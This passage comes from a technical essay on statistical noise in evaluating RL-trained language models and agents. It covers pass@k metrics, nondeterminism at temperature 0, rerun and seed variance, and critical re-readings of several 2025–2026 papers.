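The term pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero for a question that the checkpoint always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 for one that it solves half the time. All the noise therefore comes from questions that the checkpoint solves only sometimes. In *AgentLens* (2026), for example, one coding agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It passed 15 of them every time and failed one every time, so the other 16 produced all the variation in the pass rate.

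For a given score, rerun noise is largest when every question has the same chance of success. The 8.4 points calculated earlier for a score of 30 on AIME24 are therefore an upper limit on the rerun noise of a single run, and the actual noise is usually much lower.

Two test runs are enough for a rough estimate of a single run's standard error. If the agent gets D of the N questions right in only one of the two runs, the standard error is about √(D/2)/N. With 100 such questions out of 500, that is √50/500, or 1.4 percentage points.

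### Pass@k and pass^k

The same m attempts give two other measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a,

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. Calculating 1 − (1 − cᵢ/m)^k instead gives too low a value on average.

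Suppose two checkpoints each attempt every question in a four-question benchmark four times. Checkpoint A succeeds 4, 4, 1 and 0 times on the four questions, and checkpoint B succeeds twice on every question.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.3% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

For A's third question, three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain the one success, so the question contributes 0.5 to pass@2 and nothing to pass^2. A leads on pass@1 and pass^2 because it reliably solves half of the questions, while B leads on pass@2 because it has some chance of solving every question.

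Pass@1 is the right measure for a user who gets one answer. Pass@k suits a user who can retry and recognise a correct result, for instance by running a program's tests. Pass^k suits a user who needs the agent to succeed every time. The choice can change the score a great deal. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent made three attempts at each of 34 hard planning and optimisation tasks. It solved 11 at least once, but only one all three times.

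RL often changes pass@1 and pass@k by different amounts, because it can make a model more reliable on questions it already sometimes solves. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepScaleR, a small RL-trained mathematics model, with the model it started from. On AIME24, DeepScaleR's pass@1 was 9.0 points higher, but its pass@10 was only 0.2 points higher. On AMC23, another competition set, its pass@1 was 6.1 points higher and its pass@10 was 1.7 points lower. *Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) summarises earlier work on mathematics in which the model without RL training often overtook the RL-trained one at large k.

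Agents may behave differently. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to search for answers to HotpotQA questions. They then tested it on 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. The trained and untrained models performed about equally with few attempts, but with 64 attempts the trained model solved 81 questions and the untrained one 77. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that RL taught the agent something new. The evidence is thin because the models differed on only six questions, five solved only by the trained model and one solved only by the untrained model.

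Pass@k is also harder to measure than pass@1. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) ran the same AIME24 evaluation 16 times, with eight attempts per question each time. The standard deviation between evaluations was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8, although both were calculated from the same attempts. Confirming a small lead on pass@8 therefore takes more repeated evaluations than confirming the same lead on pass@1.

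### Why temperature 0 does not help

Setting the temperature to 0 seems to avoid rerun noise, because the model then always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling one at random. This is called greedy decoding.

Runs still differ because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. A processor that kept three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers for each token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on which requests the server processes together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text.

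*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this happening to one prompt. When the server processed eight copies of the prompt at once instead of one, Qwen3-8B's answer changed from the 58th token on. With 32 or 128 copies, the model gave the original answer again. The format used to store numbers also affects the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran small models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware and got different outputs for 49% to 100% of the prompts.

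Scores can vary with hardware and batch size even under greedy decoding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of the AIME24 score reached 9 points in a common 16-bit format, about the same as for the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses. It was almost zero in 32-bit arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that GPU programs that fix the order of addition can also make outputs identical. Even then, an agent may receive different search results or run into a time limit.

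A greedy run follows a single path through each question and records whether it succeeds, while pass@1 at temperature 0.6 averages over all the paths the model might take. The greedy path can be much worse than the average one, so the two scores can differ even if the greedy run is perfectly repeatable. Repeatability also hides how fragile a result is, because a trivial change to the prompt could put the model on a different path.

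### Sixty thousand attempts at fixing bugs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs on the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. They ran each combination at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers used or recommended. Ten runs in each of the twelve settings produced 60,000 attempts.

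These are the mean scores, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent scaffold | R2E-Gym scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

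Within each setting, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That gap would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better estimate to use for other studies. Its median across settings was 1.5 points.

Temperature 0 never lowered the standard deviation, and in four of the six pairs the standard deviation was higher. A standard deviation calculated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so these increases may be due to chance. Temperature 0 clearly lowered the score of the RL-trained DeepSWE-preview, by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at either temperature. Changing the scaffold had an even larger effect than changing the temperature. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points lower with R2E-Gym than with nano-agent.

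Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs on the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one task from the web framework Django, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

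They conclude that small early differences grow into different strategies, and they expect longer tasks to be noisier. The Django case fits this account, but the scores give it little support. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed about ten times later, yet its score varied no less.

Repeated attempts also showed how reliably each agent solved tasks. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@5), but only 15.5% every time (pass^5). Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst case, but that is the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5. The gap between DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 is 37.4 points.

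### How many test runs a small gain needs

Suppose two agents each complete n test runs, and the standard deviation between runs is σ for both. The mean of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By the usual 5% criterion, a measured difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the true difference δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

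δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/δ²

With σ = 1.5 points, the median in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each agent. Detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs, and a 5-point gain takes 2. Detecting a 1-point gain would take 8 runs in their least noisy setting (σ = 0.7) and 51 in their noisiest (σ = 1.8).

By the same reasoning, a single run of each agent is weak evidence that one is better. With σ = 1.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, so two equally good agents would differ by more than 4 points about once in twenty comparisons.

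Small benchmarks need more runs, but each run takes less compute. If σ is 5 points on AIME24, which is typical of the small models discussed below, detecting a gain of one question (3.33 points) takes 36 runs, or 1,080 attempts per model. Thirty-six runs of SWE-bench Verified would be 18,000 attempts, each much longer. In Zhang and colleagues' table, RAPO leads AEPO on AIME24 by 0.9 points. With the same noise, confirming a lead of that size would take nearly 500 runs of each checkpoint.

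Researchers can estimate σ in a pilot and then calculate how many runs they need. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) uses a pilot of 64 runs. If the gaps are wide, a few runs are enough. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) ran eight agents three times each on software-optimisation tasks, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores changed rank.

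All of these run counts account only for rerun noise. More test runs don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions or the training seed.

### Noise on different benchmarks

A value of σ measured on one benchmark doesn't apply to another. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports σ for each benchmark in its test suite. It tested 14 models three times each, calculated the standard deviation for each model, and averaged over the models. For benchmarks that already used several attempts per question, the last column estimates the noise of a single attempt per question by multiplying the published figure by the square root of the number of attempts.

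| Benchmark | Attempts per question | Standard deviation (points) | With one attempt (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1 | 1.48 | |
| AlpacaEval | 1 | 1.24 | |
| IFEval | 1 | 0.88 | |
| ZebraLogic | 1 | 0.56 | |
| Omega | 1 | 0.56 | |
| AIME24 | 32 | 0.54 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval+ | 10 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| AGIEval | 1 | 0.43 | |
| BigBench-Hard | 1 | 0.39 | |
| LiveCodeBench | 10 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| MBPP+ | 10 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
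| MATH | 1 | 0.25 | |
| MMLU | 1 | 0.22 | |
| PopQA | 1 | 0.16 | |

AIME24 looks fairly stable here only because each model made 32 attempts at every problem. With one attempt, it would be the noisiest benchmark in the table. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the same point about LiveCodeBench, a programming test that moved out of the noisy group once the team ran it ten times per model. This much repetition takes a lot of compute, and evaluation used between 10% and 20% of the compute budget while the team was developing its 7B recipe.

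The number of questions explains much of the difference in standard deviation between benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, gives an average standard deviation of 3.1 points for a benchmark with 100 questions and at most 0.2 for several large ones. The model also matters, since a stronger one may solve most questions every time, leaving few that it solves only some of the time. The Olmo figures are therefore a rough guide for planning, and a paper about a weaker agent should measure its own standard deviations.

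### A sober look at RL gains

In April 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues examined how much of the reported progress in mathematical reasoning remained when models were tested repeatedly. They first ran nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

The paper's text gives a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can hardly be a standard deviation, because independent attempts at AIME24's 30 problems cannot produce one above 9.1, and the main results table contains none above 9.0. It is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. Either way, a single run on AIME24 gives a poor estimate of pass@1. The paper recommends at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Averaging ten runs would reduce a standard deviation of 5 points to a standard error of 1.6.

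They then varied the test set-up:

- Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but noisier ones.
- Models did best with a mathematics prompt in their own chat format. Leaving out the chat format lowered the scores, especially those of instruction-tuned models.
- Lower limits on output length cut off answers and reduced accuracy. Answers close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong.
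- On five computing clusters, the same model's AIME24 score differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and up to 6 for a 7B model.

With ten runs per hardware cluster, rerun noise alone would put the highest and lowest of the five cluster means about 3 to 6 points apart. The 6-point spread for the 7B model could therefore be mostly chance, though hardware may well have added something for the 1.5B model. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise choosing the best temperature for each model. This is fair only if the temperature, like the checkpoint, is chosen on separate validation questions.

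Finally, they re-tested published models with the same software set-up on machines that anyone can rent. They ran each model ten times on the AIME and AMC sets and three times on the larger ones. The table shows some of the results as means with the standard deviation between runs. R1-Distill is a distilled model, meaning its developers trained it on the written-out reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

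| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model)** | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B base (starting model)** | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
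| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | 77.9 ± 0.8 |
| Open Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for comparison | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |

Among the RL-trained versions of R1-Distill, Hochlehnert and colleagues consider only DeepScaleR's gains robust. The improvements of 10 to 15 points originally reported for Open-RS disappeared, and Tu and colleagues' later re-test also put Open-RS3 well behind DeepScaleR. FastCuRL improved on AIME24, but Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that its gain did not carry over significantly to AIME25.

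RL on base models held up better. Three methods raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3 to between 76.5 and 79.4 on MATH500, although some of that gain may come from learning the answer format. On AIME25 they gained at most 2 points. Open Reasoner-Zero beat the Instruct version of its starting model on five of the six benchmarks. The exception was Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, where it scored 31.6 and the Instruct model scored 34.9, although Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it won on all six.

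They judge the distilled models somewhat too harshly. They argue that the gains on AIME24 fall within the range of scores that R1-Distill itself produced from run to run. That comparison would suit a single run, but their scores are means of ten runs, and the standard error of the mean is less than a third of the standard deviation. FastCuRL's lead over R1-Distill is 3.7 standard errors on AIME24 and 2.3 on AIME25. STILL-3's lead is 2.6 standard errors on AIME24 but only 0.7 on AIME25, and Open-RS3's lead on AIME24 is 0.5. So FastCuRL probably did improve on these problems, while Open-RS3 shows no sign of improvement. With only 30 problems in each set, the evidence for improvement on competition problems in general is weaker.

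Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised training on a stronger model's solutions gave larger and more consistent gains than RL. However, their two groups aren't entirely separate, because one of the models they list as supervised, Eurus-2 PRIME, comes from a paper titled *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*.

### What later work found

*A Sober Look* tested only small models, and many of the RL-trained ones started from a distilled model that was already good at mathematics. It concluded that reliable and scalable RL recipes were still lacking, but that conclusion applies to the open models of early 2025. Later results are more favourable to RL, at least for long training runs.

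The developers of *Olmo 3* also applied RL to models that had learned from other models' reasoning, with 32 attempts at every AIME problem. These are the results for their 32B model:

| Stage | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 76.0 | 70.7 |
| After 750 steps of RL | 76.8 | 72.5 |
| After 2,300 steps of RL | 80.6 | 78.1 |

The average standard deviation for AIME24 in their suite was 0.54 points, so rerun noise could explain the first gain on AIME24 but not the later 3.8-point gain. The longer training also raised the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. For the 7B model, RL lowered the AIME24 score from 74.6 to 71.6 but raised the AIME25 score from 62.7 to 64.6.

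The later 32B checkpoint came from continuing the team's best RL run for another three weeks. The repeated attempts give a precise score for that checkpoint, but they can't show how a second training run with the same recipe would have scored.

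## Repeating the training as well as the test

Suppose a method's checkpoints average a true pass@1 of 40%, and one training run happens to produce a checkpoint at 42%. Testing that checkpoint a thousand times will confirm its 42% but won't reveal that the method's average is 40%.

The sample size for a claim about methods is therefore the number of training runs. Testing one ARPO checkpoint and one GRPO checkpoint ten times each still gives a sample of only one training run per method.

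### What a training seed changes

RL runs on a language model normally start from the same weights, so the seed affects only what happens afterwards. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated their training with three seeds, which controlled the order of the training questions and the sampling of the model's attempts. LoRA adds another source of variation because it freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, some of which start at random values. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) varied those starting values and the data order.

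Small differences between runs can grow in RL because the model produces its own training data. If one run happens to find a correct answer to a hard question and another doesn't, the two models receive different updates and then sample their next attempts from different distributions.

Even two training runs with the same seed can give different results, because rounding in GPU arithmetic can make them diverge. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, trained a GRPO baseline twice with seed 42 and the same settings, once for their main comparison and once for a study of their method's components. On 90 AIME problems, the first model had a pass@128 of 41.7% and the second 37.8%. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the new method's 3.0-point lead over GRPO in the main comparison, also measured at pass@128. Some of the gap comes from sampling during the test, because pass@128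 is a noisy measure. Even so, it is safer not to assume that reusing a seed will reproduce a training run.

### Seeds in deep reinforcement learning

Researchers met this problem earlier in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn to play video games or control simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues argued that papers with few runs per task should report intervals instead of bare averages, and should combine results across tasks so that a few extreme runs cannot dominate. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues,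 2026) cites both papers as reasons for the large seed comparison described below.

The networks in that earlier work mostly started from random weights. A language model has already learned a great deal before RL begins, so the seed might matter less.

### How much scores vary between seeds

Sometimes it does matter less, but published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. Two more studies help show the range. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) retrained three kinds of search agent, all built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems.

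| Study | Training | Test | Seeds | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | supervised, 35B model with adapters | 1,000 Greek questions | 3 | 4.4 |
| Ma and colleagues | RL or supervised, 3B search agents | average exact match on seven question-answering sets | 5 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | the same agents | Bamboogle alone | 5 | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | RL, 7B programming models | LiveCodeBench | 3 | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
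| Zheng and colleagues | RL, 32B programming models | LiveCodeBench | 3 | at most 0.5 |
| Liang and colleagues | GRPO, 7B base model | average over 12 benchmarks | 12 | 0.8 (from the published interval) |
| Xiao and colleagues | RL, 9B vision-language model | average over 14 image benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 |

Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted a model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points. That range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

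Most of the low run's deficit came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the other two runs. It also omitted the requested answer line on 41% of all questions, against 10% and 3%. In one reported case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Two scores near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure than an even scatter. The training was supervised, so 4.4 points isn't an estimate for GRPO, though an RL run can fail in the same way.

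The search agents' results show how much the test itself contributes to the spread between seeds. On NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, three large sets of questions that need only one search step, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 to 1.0 points. On HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue it was 0.9 to 1.5. For the same checkpoints on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, it was 2.2 to 2.8. These figures include any rerun noise left in the scores, so the weights probably differed less than the Bamboogle figures suggest.

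Averaging over benchmarks removes only part of the variation between seeds. The standard deviations of Ma and colleagues' seven-benchmark averages are 0.7 to 0.8 points, but they would be 0.4 to 0.6 if a seed's effects on different benchmarks were independent. This suggests that a run that scores well on one benchmark tends to score well on others.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the smaller variation at 32B to larger models being less sensitive. That may be right, but their two models also come from different families and had different training before RL. The RL method can also affect the variation. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same model, data and seeds for both methods, plain GRPO had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while a variant that gives some attempts more weight had one of about 4.0. The standard deviation measured for a baseline is therefore only a guess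 at the new method's.

### An interval from three seeds

A paired comparison over seeds trains both methods with the same list of seeds and takes the difference within each seed. For n differences with mean d̄ and standard deviation s,

95% interval = d̄ ± t × s / √n

where t is a critical value that depends on n. Xiao and colleagues provide a good example. Their method, VEP-RL, compares where the model looks in an image during correct and incorrect attempts, and uses the contrast to decide which attempts and tokens deserve more credit. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with VEP-RL and with DAPO and averaged accuracy over 14 benchmarks:

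| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | +3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | +3.70 |
| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | +2.50 |

The mean difference is 3.15 and the standard deviation of the three differences is 0.61, so the standard error is 0.61/√3 = 0.35. The critical t value for three seeds is 4.30, which gives an interval of 3.15 ± 1.50, or 1.64 to 4.65 points, with zero well outside it.

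The critical value is 4.30 rather than the usual 1.96 because three differences give a poor estimate of their own standard deviation, s. They may lie close together by luck, which makes s too small and the result look too certain. Once we know the mean, only two of the three differences can vary freely, so s has two degrees of freedom. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their standard deviation of 4.4 points, also from three runs, is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 27.7. Liang and colleagues tested 14 configurations of another 7B model with three seeds each and got standard deviations from 0.11 to 4.09 points.

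If we used 1.96 with three seeds, the "95%" interval would contain the true difference only 81% of the time. The correct values shrink quickly as seeds are added:

| Seeds | Degrees of freedom | Critical value t | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12.71 | 8.98 s |
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.24 s |
| 12 | 11 | 2.20 | 0.64 s |

Going from three seeds to five halves the confidence interval. Winning on all three seeds is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if two methods are equally good, one or the other will do so a quarter of the time. VEP-RL's result is convincing because the differences are large compared with their spread.

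The interval covers only one of the three models in the paper, and the gains on the other two (2.44 and 1.93 points over the best baseline) rest on one training run each. It also leaves out any uncertainty from the choice of the 14 benchmarks. If one method was better tuned than the others, the interval wouldn't show it, because every seed would share that advantage.

### A gain on one seed

Cao and colleagues' method, Cue-GRPO, sorts the correct solutions in a group by the mathematical steps they use and gives more credit to the rarer kinds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Cue-GRPO and with GRPO, and each checkpoint then attempted 90 AIME problems 256 times. Seed 42 was the main experiment:

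| Seed | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Difference in pass@1 | Difference in pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The gain in pass@1 looks solid if we consider only seed 42. Each checkpoint was tested on 23,040 attempts, so the standard error of the difference due to rerun noise is at most 0.25 points. Cao and colleagues also compared the two checkpoints problem by problem and found that Cue-GRPO gave more correct answers on 29 problems and GRPO on 15. On average, Cue-GRPO had 2.5 more correct attempts per problem, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 4.1. So this Cue-GRPO checkpoint is better than this GRPO checkpoint, and it would probably be better on similar problems too.

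The other two seeds reverse the order. The mean difference in pass@1 is 0.13 points, with a standard deviation of 0.78 and an interval from −1.80 to 2.06, so there is no detectable gain from the method. The thousands of attempts and the problem-by-problem test could not have revealed this, because both used the same pair of checkpoints.

For pass@256, however, the three differences give an interval above zero, from 0.76 to 5.98 points. This fits the purpose of the method, which is to preserve rare solutions so that at least one of many attempts succeeds. But the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests, because pass@256 is one of eight values of k that the paper reports. The paper's main summary measure, the average height of the pass@k curve up to 256 attempts, rose by 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, which gives an interval of −0.98 to 4.58.

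Seed 42 gave the largest gain on all of these measures. If the paper had reported only that seed, readers would have thought the gain was larger than the three-seed average. This is no sign that Cao and colleagues picked the seed for its result, since one of the three had to give the largest gain and 42 is a common default. Xiao and colleagues also used it, as did Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

### Thirteen configurations with twelve seeds

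DataFlex-RL, from September 2026, is the most thorough seed comparison here. Many RL papers propose better ways to use the training data, such as discarding questions that are too easy. Liang and colleagues trained 13 such configurations, including two controls, in one GRPO set-up, using the same 12 seeds for each, for a total of 156 runs.

All runs started from Qwen2.5-7B-base and used 15,000 questions, split equally among mathematics, logic and science. The model made five attempts at each question, and training lasted 300 steps. Liang and colleagues then tested every final model on 12 benchmarks and averaged the scores, giving the three subjects equal weight. The ranking of methods can depend on this weighting.

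GRPO with uniform sampling, which weights every attempt equally, raised the score from 42.01 to 49.77. The gain of 7.76 points has an interval of 7.28 to 8.25, so the model can clearly learn in this set-up. The table shows how much each refinement added, measured as a paired difference from uniform sampling in the first eight rows and from a control that kept the mix of subjects fixed in the last three.

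| Configuration | Change to the training | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | keeps only questions solved in two or three of five attempts | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| maxvar | keeps about half of each group, chosen so that rewards vary most | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
| gfpo | keeps the three attempts with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages, positive or negative | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
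| ar | gives unlikely tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | gives attempts with large advantages more weight | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| softmax | does the same with a different formula | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | gives attempts with middling rewards double weight | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
| reward_gap | takes more questions from subjects with low rewards | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
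| dump_ucb | favours subjects with large advantages or few questions so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| tscl | favours subjects where the reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

All 11 intervals include zero. Over the first three seeds, topk led the selection methods, but over 12 seeds it fell below uniform sampling.

The intervals also limit how large a missed gain could be. For seven of the eight selection and weighting methods, the upper end is below 1 point. Results for per varied so much between seeds that a gain of 1.5 points remains possible. A reported 3-point improvement from one of these methods is therefore hard to reconcile with this experiment, unless the set-up differs in some important way.

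The two controls appear to do the same thing, since both draw equally from the three subjects and give every attempt equal weight. Yet uniform sampling averaged 49.77 and the fixed mixture 49.00. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large, about 2.5 standard errors, so the two sets of runs may have differed in some unrecorded way. Liang and colleagues rightly compare the adaptive mixtures only with the control from the same set of runs. All three mixtures would have scored below the baseline if compared with the other control.

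Matching the seeds did little to reduce the noise. A lucky data order was supposed to help both methods and cancel out in the difference. Judging by the published intervals, the differences varied less than they would between unrelated runs for four of the eight methods, more for three and about the same for one. Matching showed no benefit in VEP-RL either, where seed 44 gave DAPO its best score and VEP-RL its worst. Two methods probably diverge soon after the first updates, so a shared seed leaves them with little in common. Matching takes no extra compute and stops anyone from choosing seeds separately for each method, but it isn't a reliable substitute for extra runs.

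Liang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove the methods are equal to uniform sampling or rule out gains from longer training, other settings or other kinds of data rule. In a second 12-seed experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-base, GRPO gained 10.25 points. Diffband had the highest average (21.98 against 21.12 for uniform sampling) and softmax the lowest (18.66), but the paper gives paired intervals for only three of the methods, and all three intervals include zero. The models answered in a single turn without tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about methods such as ARPO that change how an agent explores after a tool call.

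### Gains that survived retraining

Ma and colleagues' method did better. SD-Search shows the model a summary of its own attempts at a question, with a note of which succeeded, and trains it to write the search queries it would have preferred with that knowledge. They trained it with five seeds, along with two earlier methods, and measured average exact match on seven benchmarks:

| Method | Average exact match | Bamboogle |
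|---|---|---|
| AutoRefine (RL) | 40.4 ± 0.8 | 33.9 ± 2.8 |
| Thinker (supervised, with data from a 72B model) | 42.9 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 2.2 |
| SD-Search (RL) | 42.8 ± 0.8 | 40.2 ± 2.6 |

SD-Search beat AutoRefine on every seed. If we treat the runs as two independent groups of five, its 2.4-point lead has an interval of 1.2 to 3.6. The difference between SD-Search and Thinker is −0.1 points, with an interval of −1.2 to 1.0, which supports Ma and colleagues' description of the two as comparable. Retraining also confirmed the copied baseline for AutoRefine, a published average of 40.5. But Ma and colleagues did not retrain MR-Search, the best of the earlier RL methods, whose published score was only 1.4 points below SD-Search. A single run of MR-Search is not enough to settle that comparison.

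*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also supports its GRPO variant with paired training runs over three seeds. The variant rewards the model for spreading its probability over different correct solutions.

Zheng and colleagues varied how demanding the tests behind the reward were. At 32B, rewarding programs on only the small test cases gave nearly the same pass@1 as using all of them, 61.7% versus 61.6%. On the hard problems, however, programs ran out of time or memory in 17.3% of cases with the looser reward and 8.7% with the stricter one. That difference is far larger than the standard deviations between seeds, which were 1.3 and 0.9 points.

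These results don't contradict DataFlex-RL. VEP-RL and SD-Search give the model information that plain GRPO doesn't use, such as where it looked in an image or which queries worked in other attempts. Most of the rules in DataFlex-RL only change how the existing signal is weighted. The teams also had different interests, since Xiao, Ma and their colleagues were testing methods they had designed and tuned themselves, while Liang and colleagues ran other people's ideas at fixed settings. A team whose gain disappears on the second seed has less reason to publish the results for each seed, so the published cases probably overstate how often gains hold up across seeds.

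### When a second training run is too expensive

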